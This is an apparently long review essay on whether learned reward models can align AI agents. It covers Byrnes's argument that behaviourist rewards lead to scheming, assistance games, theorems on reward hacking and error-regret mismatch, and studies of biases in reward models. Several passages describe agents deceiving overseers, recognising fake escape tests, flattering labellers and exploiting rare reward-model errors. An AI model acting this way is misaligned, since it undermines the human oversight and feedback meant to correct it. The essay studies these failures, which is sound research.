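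Byrnes counters in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that an agent able to fool a human observer can also fool a classifier trained on human observers' labels. This limits most of the remedies, since continued feedback, adversarial training and blocked actions all need someone to recognise bad behaviour. They can remove many ordinary errors, including the kind in the Atari experiment, where anyone could compare the reward with the real game score, but they help much less with behaviour that people wrongly approve of.

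### An agent that stays unsure what people want

A standard reward model gives each answer one number, and the policy is trained as if that number were exact. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that an agent should instead remain uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others formalised this idea as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known example of an assistance game. The user and the agent start with the same beliefs about the user's reward function. Only the user then learns the true function, but both try to maximise it.

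An agent that is unsure what the user wants has a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants coffee and a 40% chance that they want tea. It loses 10 points for bringing the wrong drink and 1 point for asking. Guessing coffee would lose 4 points on average, so the agent asks. The same reasoning can make it accept correction, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence that the agent has misunderstood something.

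The example also shows how this protection can disappear. Once the agent is 95% sure the user wants coffee, guessing loses only 0.5 points on average, so it stops asking. If its confidence is justified, that is what the user would want. But an agent that started with the wrong range of possibilities can become confident and wrong. If it never considered that the user might not want a drink, no amount of evidence about coffee and tea will correct the mistake.

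Leike and colleagues at DeepMind object that the game replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying the agent's initial beliefs about it. They also point out that real users cannot look up their own reward function. If they could, they might write it down for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The agent cannot reliably work it out by watching people either, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Leike and colleagues nevertheless adopt the idea that a user's true goal is hidden and the agent has to learn about it through communication.

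### Spam filters and equally capable judges

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 2*, a reader gave Byrnes several reasons to be more optimistic about learned rewards. Judging an output is often easier than producing one, so a reward model should have an advantage over the policy. Developers can also make the reward model as capable as the policy, and in RLHF they already build both from language models. Learned classifiers are also often hard to fool. It is hard to write spam that gets past a good filter, and the reader thought it was also hard to trick chatbots into breaking their rules.

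Byrnes replied that some things are hard to judge however good the judge is. An agent in a laboratory may never have had a real chance to copy itself onto the internet, so its past behaviour can't settle whether it would take one. If it were tested with a fake chance, a capable agent might recognise the trap.

He also thinks the spam filter is the wrong comparison. Engineers improved spam filters through the usual debugging loop, which he expects to fail once an agent can behave well until nobody can stop it. The comparison is also weak because a spammer usually learns little about why a message failed, whereas reinforcement learning scores every attempt and adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. However, AI developers can retrain a policy or switch it off while they remain in control, which an email company cannot do to spammers.

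Byrnes's answer about equal capability is more fundamental. The agents he worries about are intelligent because they make plans, reason about obstacles and keep learning. An equally intelligent judge would have to do the same in pursuit of good ends, so it would already be the aligned artificial general intelligence that developers wanted the reward model to help them build.

However, a judge might not need all the abilities of the agent it judges. It has to understand a plan well enough to score it, but it doesn't have to carry it out. Developers could also withhold tools and lasting memory, which would leave the judge few ways to act on a bad motive. *Foom & Doom 2* argues against such a limited judge. Suppose an agent has spent six months developing the strategy for a new company. Each decision depends on what the agent learned along the way, so a supervisor without that knowledge cannot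 tell whether a decision is sensible. Checking one decision in a thousand could take nearly as much work as redoing the whole project.

This argument is convincing for long projects whose reasoning the supervisor cannot follow. It is weaker for tasks with a checkable result, or where the agent has to explain itself in steps that others can verify. Whether an equally capable judge must be an aligned agent, as Byrnes claims, therefore depends on what the judge has to assess.

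Paul Christiano, the backflip paper's lead author, proposed in 2022 that the reward function should become smarter along with the agent. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes concedes that AI assistants could stop an agent as powerful as they are from progressing very far from small omissions to serious deception. But he expects the assistants to miss something, and the agent would then learn to want to avoid getting caught, even if the assistants always contained it.

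The reader who defended learned rewards was still unsure whether they could work for hard problems, because DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek's reasons were that the policy might exploit the reward models and that retraining them would take more computing power. DeepSeek has since used a learned, rubric-guided judge for tasks that are hard to check, while keeping rules for the rest. Learned rewards are therefore now used in large-scale training, but developers still prefer fixed checks when they are available.

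### Concepts learned from human text

In 2018, Leike and colleagues speculated that alignment might be easier for agents that already understood ideas such as fairness and cooperation, since a user would only have to explain what they wanted in terms of those ideas. Language models have made this a practical possibility, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people discuss what is good, bad, kind and unfair. A reward model built from a language model starts with whatever the language model has learned about them.

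Some researchers think this removes much of the original problem. Byrnes quotes Matthew Barnett, who argues that OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell moral from immoral actions fairly reliably and usually did what he meant, not what he literally asked. Barnett takes this as evidence that identifying human values is easier than people at MIRI had suggested, though he does not consider the problem fully solved. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that models trained on human text now understand human values "fairly innately".

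Existing concepts could greatly reduce the amount of human feedback a network needs. If a network already has about a million concepts that might explain people's choices, and each well-chosen comparison rules out half of those that remain, twenty comparisons are enough to leave one, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A learner that gave equal weight to all 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort Yudkowsky's images would need a label for every image.

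But comparisons cannot distinguish between two concepts that agree on every example. Where labellers make mistakes, "answer that labellers approve of" fits the data better than "good answer", as in the earlier case of the chatbot's honesty. Pretraining makes both concepts available, since human text contains plenty about flattery and persuasion as well as goodness.

Defenders can reply that neural networks tolerate many bad labels. In one experiment with handwritten digits, networks still learned well with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. The correct label only had to be slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Systematic human error breaks that condition. If 70% of labellers prefer a confident falsehood, the wrong label is the most common one.

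A bolder argument holds that a system's values will generalise further than its abilities. Critics often assume the reverse, that a system will become competent in new situations before it behaves well in them. Proponents point out that a reward model can be a small addition to a language model, which suggests that judging is easier to learn than acting. Young children know what they want, and object when they don't get it, long before they can get it for themselves. A reward model can also be cautious and score anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas an agent that avoided everything unfamiliar would never learn to do anything new.

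The children are weak evidence, since knowing what one wants is different from knowing what is good for others. If the reward model is so cautious that it gives every unfamiliar plan a low score, the policy will learn not to propose any, which is Byrnes's objection to penalties for going out of distribution. The argument's supporters also acknowledge that a policy optimised directly against a reward model could find errors in it. The danger is greatest when the policy is unrestrained and much more capable than the reward model. A reward model that generalises well to ordinary new situations can still have errors that this optimisation would find.

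Byrnes has a different objection, which is that an agent can understand values without sharing them. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines someone with no social instincts watching a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but doesn't come to care whether Ahmed gets any. They will join the queue only if they want ice cream themselves. Byrnes compares this observer to an agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning, not to a language model that imitates people.

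Barnett's evidence therefore supports a claim about reward models better than a claim about agents. A reward model can give fair answers higher scores without caring about fairness, as long as it can recognise fairness and has learned from the comparisons to score answers by it. Whether the policy then comes to care about fairness is a separate question.

Critics add that a good understanding of people makes it easier to exploit them. Defenders reply that GPT-4 could easily describe how to bribe or threaten a labeller, yet RLHF did not teach it to do either. Threats would have been very unlike the answers of the model it started from, so the KL penalty would have discouraged them. Critics answer that bribes and threats from a chatbot wouldn't have worked anyway, because labellers knew it could neither pay nor hurt them. Telling labellers what they want to hear works better and requires a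 much smaller change in the model's answers.

### Good examples before the agent can deceive

If an agent becomes dangerous only when it is capable enough to deceive, developers might teach it good conduct before then. The commenter Noosphere89 proposed training a reward function on large amounts of synthetic data, or examples generated for the purpose. Some examples would show an AI behaving well even when the people around it behaved badly, and others would lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves safely. The crucial training would happen early, before the agent could manipulate anyone.

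Noosphere89 thinks that the choice of data matters more than the learning algorithm, and that developers have far more control over an AI's data than anyone has over a child's. They are also encouraged by Byrnes's belief that the human brain's reward system is fairly simple. If simple rewards can produce human kindness, many other simple rewards might produce something similar.

Byrnes disputes that last step. The chess program AlphaZero gets one point for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. Training with this extremely simple reward produces very complicated judgements about chess positions. A simple reward function can therefore be enough, but it has to be the right one, since reversing the signs for wins and losses would leave the reward just as simple and train the program to lose.

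He thinks that synthetic examples might make sense for a language model, but not for an agent that gets its competence from reinforcement learning. The reward function would still depend only on what the agent did, so it could not check the agent's reports of its intentions against the intentions themselves. If it rewarded the agent for confessing to bad intentions, the agent would learn to confess whether or not it had any. If it required proof, the agent could misbehave in order to report itself, and continue to misbehave secretly in other ways.

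This exchange helped prompt Byrnes to write *Self-dialogue* in 2025, as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. He says he had strong intuitions on both sides when he started. His optimist argues that the reward doesn't have to be perfect. If honesty usually leads to reward, honesty itself will start to feel good to the agent, much as people keep checking their phones even though there is often nothing new. An agent might also want reward for its own sake and still be safe, if its better motives were stronger.

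The pessimist replies that the motive can wear away without any visible change in behaviour. An agent may begin by saying things because it believes them. Sooner or later it will say something it only 95% believes and get the same reward, then something it only 90% believes, and so on. With enough experience, the agent learns that the reward depends on the statement and not on the belief behind it. Byrnes ended up siding with the pessimist. Early examples could still give an agent good motives, but his argument implies that those motives would have to survive all later training.

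### Correcting one generation at a time

Developers can release a system, study what goes wrong and improve the training for the next one, so no single reward model has to work forever. Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues that safeguards can develop incrementally along with the models, as Transformer reported in early 2026.

Garriga-Alonso went further and left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. He believes developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because no single new model will be able to overpower everyone else. New models require huge investments, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far been only moderately better than their predecessors. His view challenges Yudkowsky's assumption that people must succeed on the first critical try.

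Researchers can also practise on failures they create deliberately. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, values "model organisms" for this reason. These are AI systems that researchers have made misaligned in a controlled setting, named after the simple species, such as fruit flies, that biologists study. Because researchers know what is wrong with the system, they can measure whether a proposed remedy works.

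Repeated correction only deals with failures that people notice. Labellers may not have time to check references, for example, so they might reward answers with detailed but false citations. Some harms also take years to appear, as they did with leaded petrol. A developer who relied on labellers' ratings would see improvement in both cases. Noticing the problem would require a better test than the training ratings, such as having an expert look up every citation.

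The optimists at Anthropic accept that the hardest problem is still to come. Leike described the work in early 2026 as alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods for using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability.

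One hope is that each generation of trustworthy AI can help people oversee the next. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes had objected that the AI assistants would be scheming too. A reader raised this hope in the comments, and Byrnes accepted it as a valid counterargument and revised the passage. He still rejects the plan because he thinks nobody knows how to make the first trustworthy agent of the kind he has in mind. He also argues that to understand a more advanced agent, the assistant would have to learn the same new ideas and options, which might change its own motives.

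People who think the technical problem is manageable still disagree about the danger. Hubinger has said that if alignment only requires developers to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, it is about as hard as building a steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues in reply that people would probably still die unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. Engineers could learn from a steam engine that broke down or killed its driver, but a sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Russell also believes safe AI is possible, but in December 2025 he said companies would not build it without regulation, according to Transformer. He said they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from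 nuclear reactors.

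## Does accuracy on the training comparisons guarantee a good result?

Developers can measure how often a reward model predicts labellers' choices on comparisons it has not seen. As with the tank photographs, this test measures accuracy only on examples from the same source, but during reinforcement learning the policy starts to write answers that the starting model almost never wrote.

Lukas Fluri, in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* (2025), summarises a mathematical study of this problem that he carried out with Joar Skalse and four other colleagues. They asked when a reward model with a low average error is certain to produce a good policy. They judged a policy by its regret, which is how much true reward it loses compared with the best available policy:

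regret(π) = (J(best) − J(π)) / (J(best) − J(worst))

Here J(π) is the average true reward that policy π collects, so the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low average error but the policy that maximises its scores has high regret.

### A rare answer with a large error

Suppose that 0.01% of the starting model's answers are of one bad kind, which the reward model overrates by 10 points. It misjudges every other answer by only 0.01 points. Its average error is

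0.0001 × 10 + 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011 points

Answers of the bad kind contribute less than a tenth of that average. Comparisons would not reveal the problem either, because only about one random pair of answers in 5,000 includes one of the bad kind.

To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the bad answers are only slightly worse than the rest, so that the reward model scores them about 10 points higher. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest score writes nothing else. With a penalty of weight β, each answer's share is again proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), so the ratio of bad answers to all others is

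0.0001 × exp(10/β) : 0.9999

Bad answers make up more than half of the output when exp(10/β) is greater than 9,999, so when β is less than 10/ln(9,999), or about 1.09. They make up 1.5% of the output when β is 2 and 69% when β is 1.

The threshold depends on how bad the answers really are, because overrating an answer is dangerous only when the error is larger than the true difference in quality. If the answers' true scores were 5 points below the rest, the gap in learned scores would be 5 points and the threshold would fall to 0.54. If their true scores were 10 points below, the error would only bring them level with the other answers, and the policy would gain no reward by writing them more often.

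### When training data are safe

Fluri and colleagues' definition of safety covers every reward model that could pass the accuracy test. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and D the distribution of training examples, which for a chatbot are prompts with answers. A developer chooses an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L. The distribution D is safe if every reward model that satisfies

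average over D of |R̂ − R| / (max R − min R) ≤ ε

leads to a regret below L when a policy maximises R̂, with or without a penalty. A single reward model that passes the accuracy test and leads to a bad policy is enough to make D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

One encouraging theorem shows that if D gives some probability to every action in every situation, then for any regret limit above zero, there is an ε small enough to make D safe. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the learned reward must get closer to the true one everywhere, until a policy that is best for the learned reward is also good for the true one.

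The difficulty is how small ε has to be. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe, without a penalty, if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. They also show that this bound is tight up to a factor of √2. The smallest probability in D makes the guarantee useless for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers that are ten fragments long, so the rarest has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷. For a regret limit of 0.1, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁸ of the full range of rewards.

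Developers will instead fix a realistic ε and hope that their data are good enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is then unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and D gives a total probability of less than ε to everything that policy does. A learned reward could match the true reward everywhere except on what the bad policy does, and give that policy the highest available score at every step. Its average error would still be below ε, because those cases have a total probability of less than ε and no single error can exceed the full range of rewards.

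One example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give the harmful answer in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Hardly any training examples look like that, so a reward model could score answers in this style highly and still have a low average error.

Adding examples of cat emojis would fix that style but not the general problem. Suppose ε is 1% and there are 100 bad policies, each with a style of answer that none of the others uses. The 100 styles' shares of any data set add up to at most 100%, so at least one style makes up no more than 1% of it. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe when there are at least 1/ε such policies.

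The paper also shows that, when there is no penalty, a distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a particular list of linear inequalities. Writing down the list requires knowing the true reward, so this test works only in toy problems.

### What a KL penalty rescues

The KL penalty discourages unusual answers, and Fluri and colleagues prove that it helps in one respect. If D covers every possible action, and the starting model is not already the best compromise between true reward and penalty, then a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the starting model. But the guarantee sets no minimum for the improvement, and ε may again have to be impossibly small.

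For a fixed ε, the penalty does not make every distribution safe. Under a heavier penalty, the policy switches to a bad answer only if the reward model overrates it by more. That answer must then be rarer for the average error to stay within ε, but a large space of possible answers contains many very rare ones.

The theorem closest to actual practice is about RLHF. It assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, that the answers they compare come from the starting model, and that a KL penalty keeps the policy near that model. Suppose every prompt has at least one answer that is bad enough and that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Then some reward model predicts the labellers' choices to within ε, yet the policy that best balances that reward model's scores against the penalty has a regret of at least L. Fluri and colleagues expect real language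 models to meet these conditions, because they assign most of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers.

Accuracy on the comparisons therefore does not guarantee a good result, even with the penalty. The penalty for an unusual answer rises only with the logarithm of its rarity. With β at 0.1, the penalty for turning a one-in-a-billion answer into the usual answer is 0.1 × ln(10⁹), or about 2.1 points. If the reward model scores that answer 3 points above the rest, the switch still raises the reward after the penalty is subtracted.

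### Errors with heavy tails

The protection the penalty gives also depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the learned reward into true value plus error and compares two kinds of error. The probability of light-tailed errors falls at least exponentially as they get larger, while that of heavy-tailed errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

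Suppose the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of it overrating an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. A policy that picks answers overrated by more than 1,000 points 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of reward on average, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. If it instead picks answers overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 attempts, the average gain is still at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With rarer and larger errors, a policy can gain any amount of reward for almost no KL penalty. Nearly all of its answers are still the same as the starting model's, so they are hardly better overall.

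With a light-tailed error whose chance of exceeding t points is e^(−t), both strategies have a divergence of about 10, so looking for more extreme errors no longer reduces the divergence needed to reach a given reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

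It is a strong assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality. If the model makes mistakes only about mediocre answers, selecting for the highest scores can favour overrated mediocre answers over excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give a case of this kind in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, yet strong selection yields answers no better than average.

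Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on 30,000 sequences of random word fragments and 16,000 chatbot answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the medium-sized model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for sequences that this model overrated found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points, with a divergence of more than 13. The researchers could not search every possible sequence, so a more powerful method might find worse errors.

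The theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that over-optimisation should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Other researchers have measured over-optimisation in language models, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

"Catastrophic" in their title means only that the trained model earns a very high score but is no better than the starting model. That outcome wastes the training, but it is far from the disaster Yudkowsky has in mind. The policies in their proof are also only one way to get a high score, and training may produce different ones.

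### Proxies that a policy can hack

A more demanding standard would be a reward that no amount or method of optimisation could turn against its designers. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. In symbols, with J₁ for the proxy and J₂ for the true reward, there are policies π and π′ such that

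J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition applies to any proxy, whether a network learned it or a person wrote it.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, the reverse of the owner's ranking, so it is hackable. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

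A proxy that is safe for a robot with a few fixed plans can become hackable when the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores 1 point under the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but the owner would give them 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a policy can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The same holds when considering only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

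This does not contradict Leike and colleagues' proof that a suitable reward function exists. They needed a reward for which the policy that maximizes it behaves acceptably, whereas an unhackable proxy must never reverse the true reward's ranking of any two policies, including policies that appear only partway through training.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and recommend treating them as aids to training a policy, not as specifications to maximise. Developers would train the policy in a controlled setting and check it before using it. The result also makes it harder to defend rewards for narrow tasks. A reward for clean rooms is a proxy for everything the owner cares about, so maximising it could damage something it leaves out. To avoid this, a reward would have to include people's broader values, which might be impossible. The alternatives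 Skalse and colleagues list include imitating people and constraining what the agent may do.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges that its definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only ranking error is to place a brilliant policy too low. In the paper's example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it does little harm if the dishwashing reward undervalues that achievement. A hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice, particularly if developers limit how far they optimise it.

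### Stopping before the true reward falls

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated true rewards at random, made proxy rewards that differed from them by varying amounts, and optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

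One explanation for why training on a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction through it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch raises both rewards. After the policy turns at a face, moving in a direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

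This picture gives a rule for when to stop. If a developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, they should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance that the policy moves falls below sin(θ) times the steepest gain possible. For an angle of 30 degrees, that means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall.

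In the experiments, the rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It loses this much because it protects against all the possible true rewards, most of which would have kept rising. It also fails if the developer underestimates the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but reliable measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. That could work for tasks that experts can judge, but developers would have no sound way to estimate the angle for an agent whose plans nobody can evaluate.

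### What comparisons cannot reveal

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts failures into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. A large error on a rare answer is a case of misgeneralisation, and better data would help. Ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data if several reward functions fit everything the labellers do.

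Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward different kinds of data leave. They found that labellers who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more than those who never do.

Suppose a person prefers outcome C to B and B to A, and always chooses the outcome they prefer. Their choices fit the values 0, 1 and 10 for A, B and C, but they fit 0, 9 and 10 equally well. The difference matters when an agent has to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so it is much better than B under the first set of values and much worse under the second. If the person instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick B over A 73% of the time under the first set and 99.99% under the second, so a reward model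 could distinguish the two sets given enough comparisons.

That extra information is reliable only to the extent that people's mistakes follow the formula. If labellers err for other reasons, such as being drawn to confident falsehoods, the reward model will represent their errors as part of what they value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely behave exactly as such formulas assume.

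Ambiguity about the reward function is often harmless. If every reward function that fits the data has the same best policy, it doesn't matter which one the network learns. Given unlimited comparisons with the right kind of noise, the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons.

That assurance does not hold in a new environment. Comparisons cannot determine the reward for events that were impossible in the old environment, so its value there depends on the network's inductive bias. Yudkowsky illustrated this gap with molecular smiles. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards inferred from people's behaviour. If an action's consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that action an average reward of that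 value.

### The hope for a complete theory

Skalse sees these results as the start of a larger theory. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), he says a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" might be possible in one to three years if more people worked on it. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying what an AI system should do. The theory would show which reward learning methods produce a good enough reward, how much data they need, and what goes wrong when their assumptions about people are false.

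He thinks testing alone cannot give enough assurance about very powerful systems, and he wants guarantees based on assumptions anyone can examine. Like Leike and colleagues, he values rewards because they allow solutions nobody could have demonstrated. He thinks imitation could make a chess program slightly superhuman by combining many players' best moves, but could not lead it to invent entirely new strategies.

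A commenter doubted that the agenda "tackles" outer alignment, and thought it would mainly help identify which reward functions people can realistically specify. Skalse replied that he did mean it could come close to solving the problem. He expects the theory either to prove that some form of reward learning can work in practice or to explain why none can. Another commenter called this the only sane approach, because tests only show how a model behaves in the environments where people test it.

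Skalse made his estimate without counting on strong AI proof assistants, which have since arrived. Proofs may therefore be easier to get than sound assumptions to base them on. Any guarantee about human values rests on an assumption about how people's choices reflect what they care about, and no proof can establish that assumption. Skalse accepts that reward learning will always depend on imperfect assumptions about psychology and ethics, so he wants to know how much damage small mistakes in them would do.

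He also concedes that the agenda does not address inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem. Inner alignment means getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers specified. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution would still apply even if a reward were proven exactly right.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems about safe data, like Yudkowsky's calculation about black-and-white images, prove that terrible functions can fit the data, but not that training is likely to produce one. Similar reasoning would count against almost any neural network, since a network with excellent test results could in principle fail completely on some rare category. Many networks work well anyway, because training does not pick at random among the functions that fit the data.

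Fluri and colleagues expect real reward models to do better than the worst case, and they describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that the problem their theorems describe might explain why developers find it hard to eliminate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. They do not determine how many real failures this problem causes.

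An optimised policy is also a harsher test of a reward model than an ordinary user is. Suppose there are a million kinds of rare, bad answer, and a very good reward model has a one in 10,000 chance of seriously overrating each kind. It would still overrate about 100 of them, and a policy needs to find only one. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) reports that reward models often fail on unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs, and attributes this partly to gaps in the available data. Average accuracy is therefore too optimistic a guide to what a policy will find, even though the worst case exaggerates how badly the network performs as a whole.

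The theorems also describe a developer who collects data once, trains a reward model and then optimises fully against it. However, Christiano and colleagues' method collects comparisons throughout training, which changes D. Once the bad answers in the worked example make up 69% of the output, they also dominate the next batch of comparisons, and labellers can mark them down. The more an error affects a policy's output, the faster new data will expose it. Exposing all the errors may take many rounds if there are many bad styles, and labellers still have to recognise the bad answers.

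A system can have high regret without causing irreversible harm. A chatbot that always answers with useless flattery could have a regret close to 1, and its developers could withdraw it the same day. The "doomed" claim assumes that the harm is irreversible, and none of these theorems addresses that assumption.

The theorems show that a high score on held-out comparisons is not enough to make a reward model safe to maximise. Writing rewards by hand does not easily avoid the problem, because those rewards are proxies too and the hackability result also applies to them. The remaining danger depends on which errors trained reward models make in practice and how hard those errors are for a policy to find.

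## What reward models turn out to value, and how they judge unfamiliar inputs

Critics who say that a learned reward model generalises unpredictably may mean that it gives high scores to unfamiliar answers that people would reject, or that nobody can foresee which answers it will misjudge. The difference matters because developers can correct or work around errors they expect. Since 2025, several research groups have tested trained reward models in ways that bear on both complaints.

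### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues tested ten freely available reward models on a question narrow enough that they could check every possible reply, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every word, word fragment and symbol in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters.

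Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to very different words. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Each also gave one of its lowest scores to a word for a group of people, "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other.

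To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. They changed the question to allow longer answers, then measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The average between a reward model and the website's users was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

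The users were volunteers who don't represent the public, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of the gap between people and models comes from how they were compared. The disagreement between models is harder to explain this way, because all ten scored the same answers to the same question. Developers are therefore wrong to treat leading reward models as interchangeable, at least for questions like this one.

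The users ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups often appear in the unsafe answers that labellers reject, so reward models learn to give the words themselves low scores. Consistent with this, when they searched for the short answers that one model scored lowest, strings containing "Jews" came up both as answers to what the greatest thing ever is and as answers to what the worst is. A model that had only learned to treat the group as bad should have scored the word well on the second question, so the low scores on both suggest that it learned to penalise any mention of the group.

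The models were also less reliable about bad answers than good ones. The τ between people and models was 0.19 among the 100 items that users ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most models placed it well above the bottom. Asking about the "worst" thing made the scores of five of the ten models more sensitive to differences between negative words. Labellers normally choose the better of two answers, and the researchers think this may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. Developers need models that can do this when they want to prevent harm.

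Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because common words are more often positive. After allowing for this, the researchers still found the effect in eight of the ten models when they asked about the worst thing, but in only two when they asked about the best. A word's frequency has no bearing on whether it is a good answer, so they suspected that the bias came from the language models on which developers had built the reward models.

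### Preferences inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this suspicion on the same ten reward models. They used psychologists' lists of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words, such as "love" and "friends". Across 54 versions of the question, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, five of a Gemma model's ten highest-scoring answers were communion words and none were agency words. For a Llama model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

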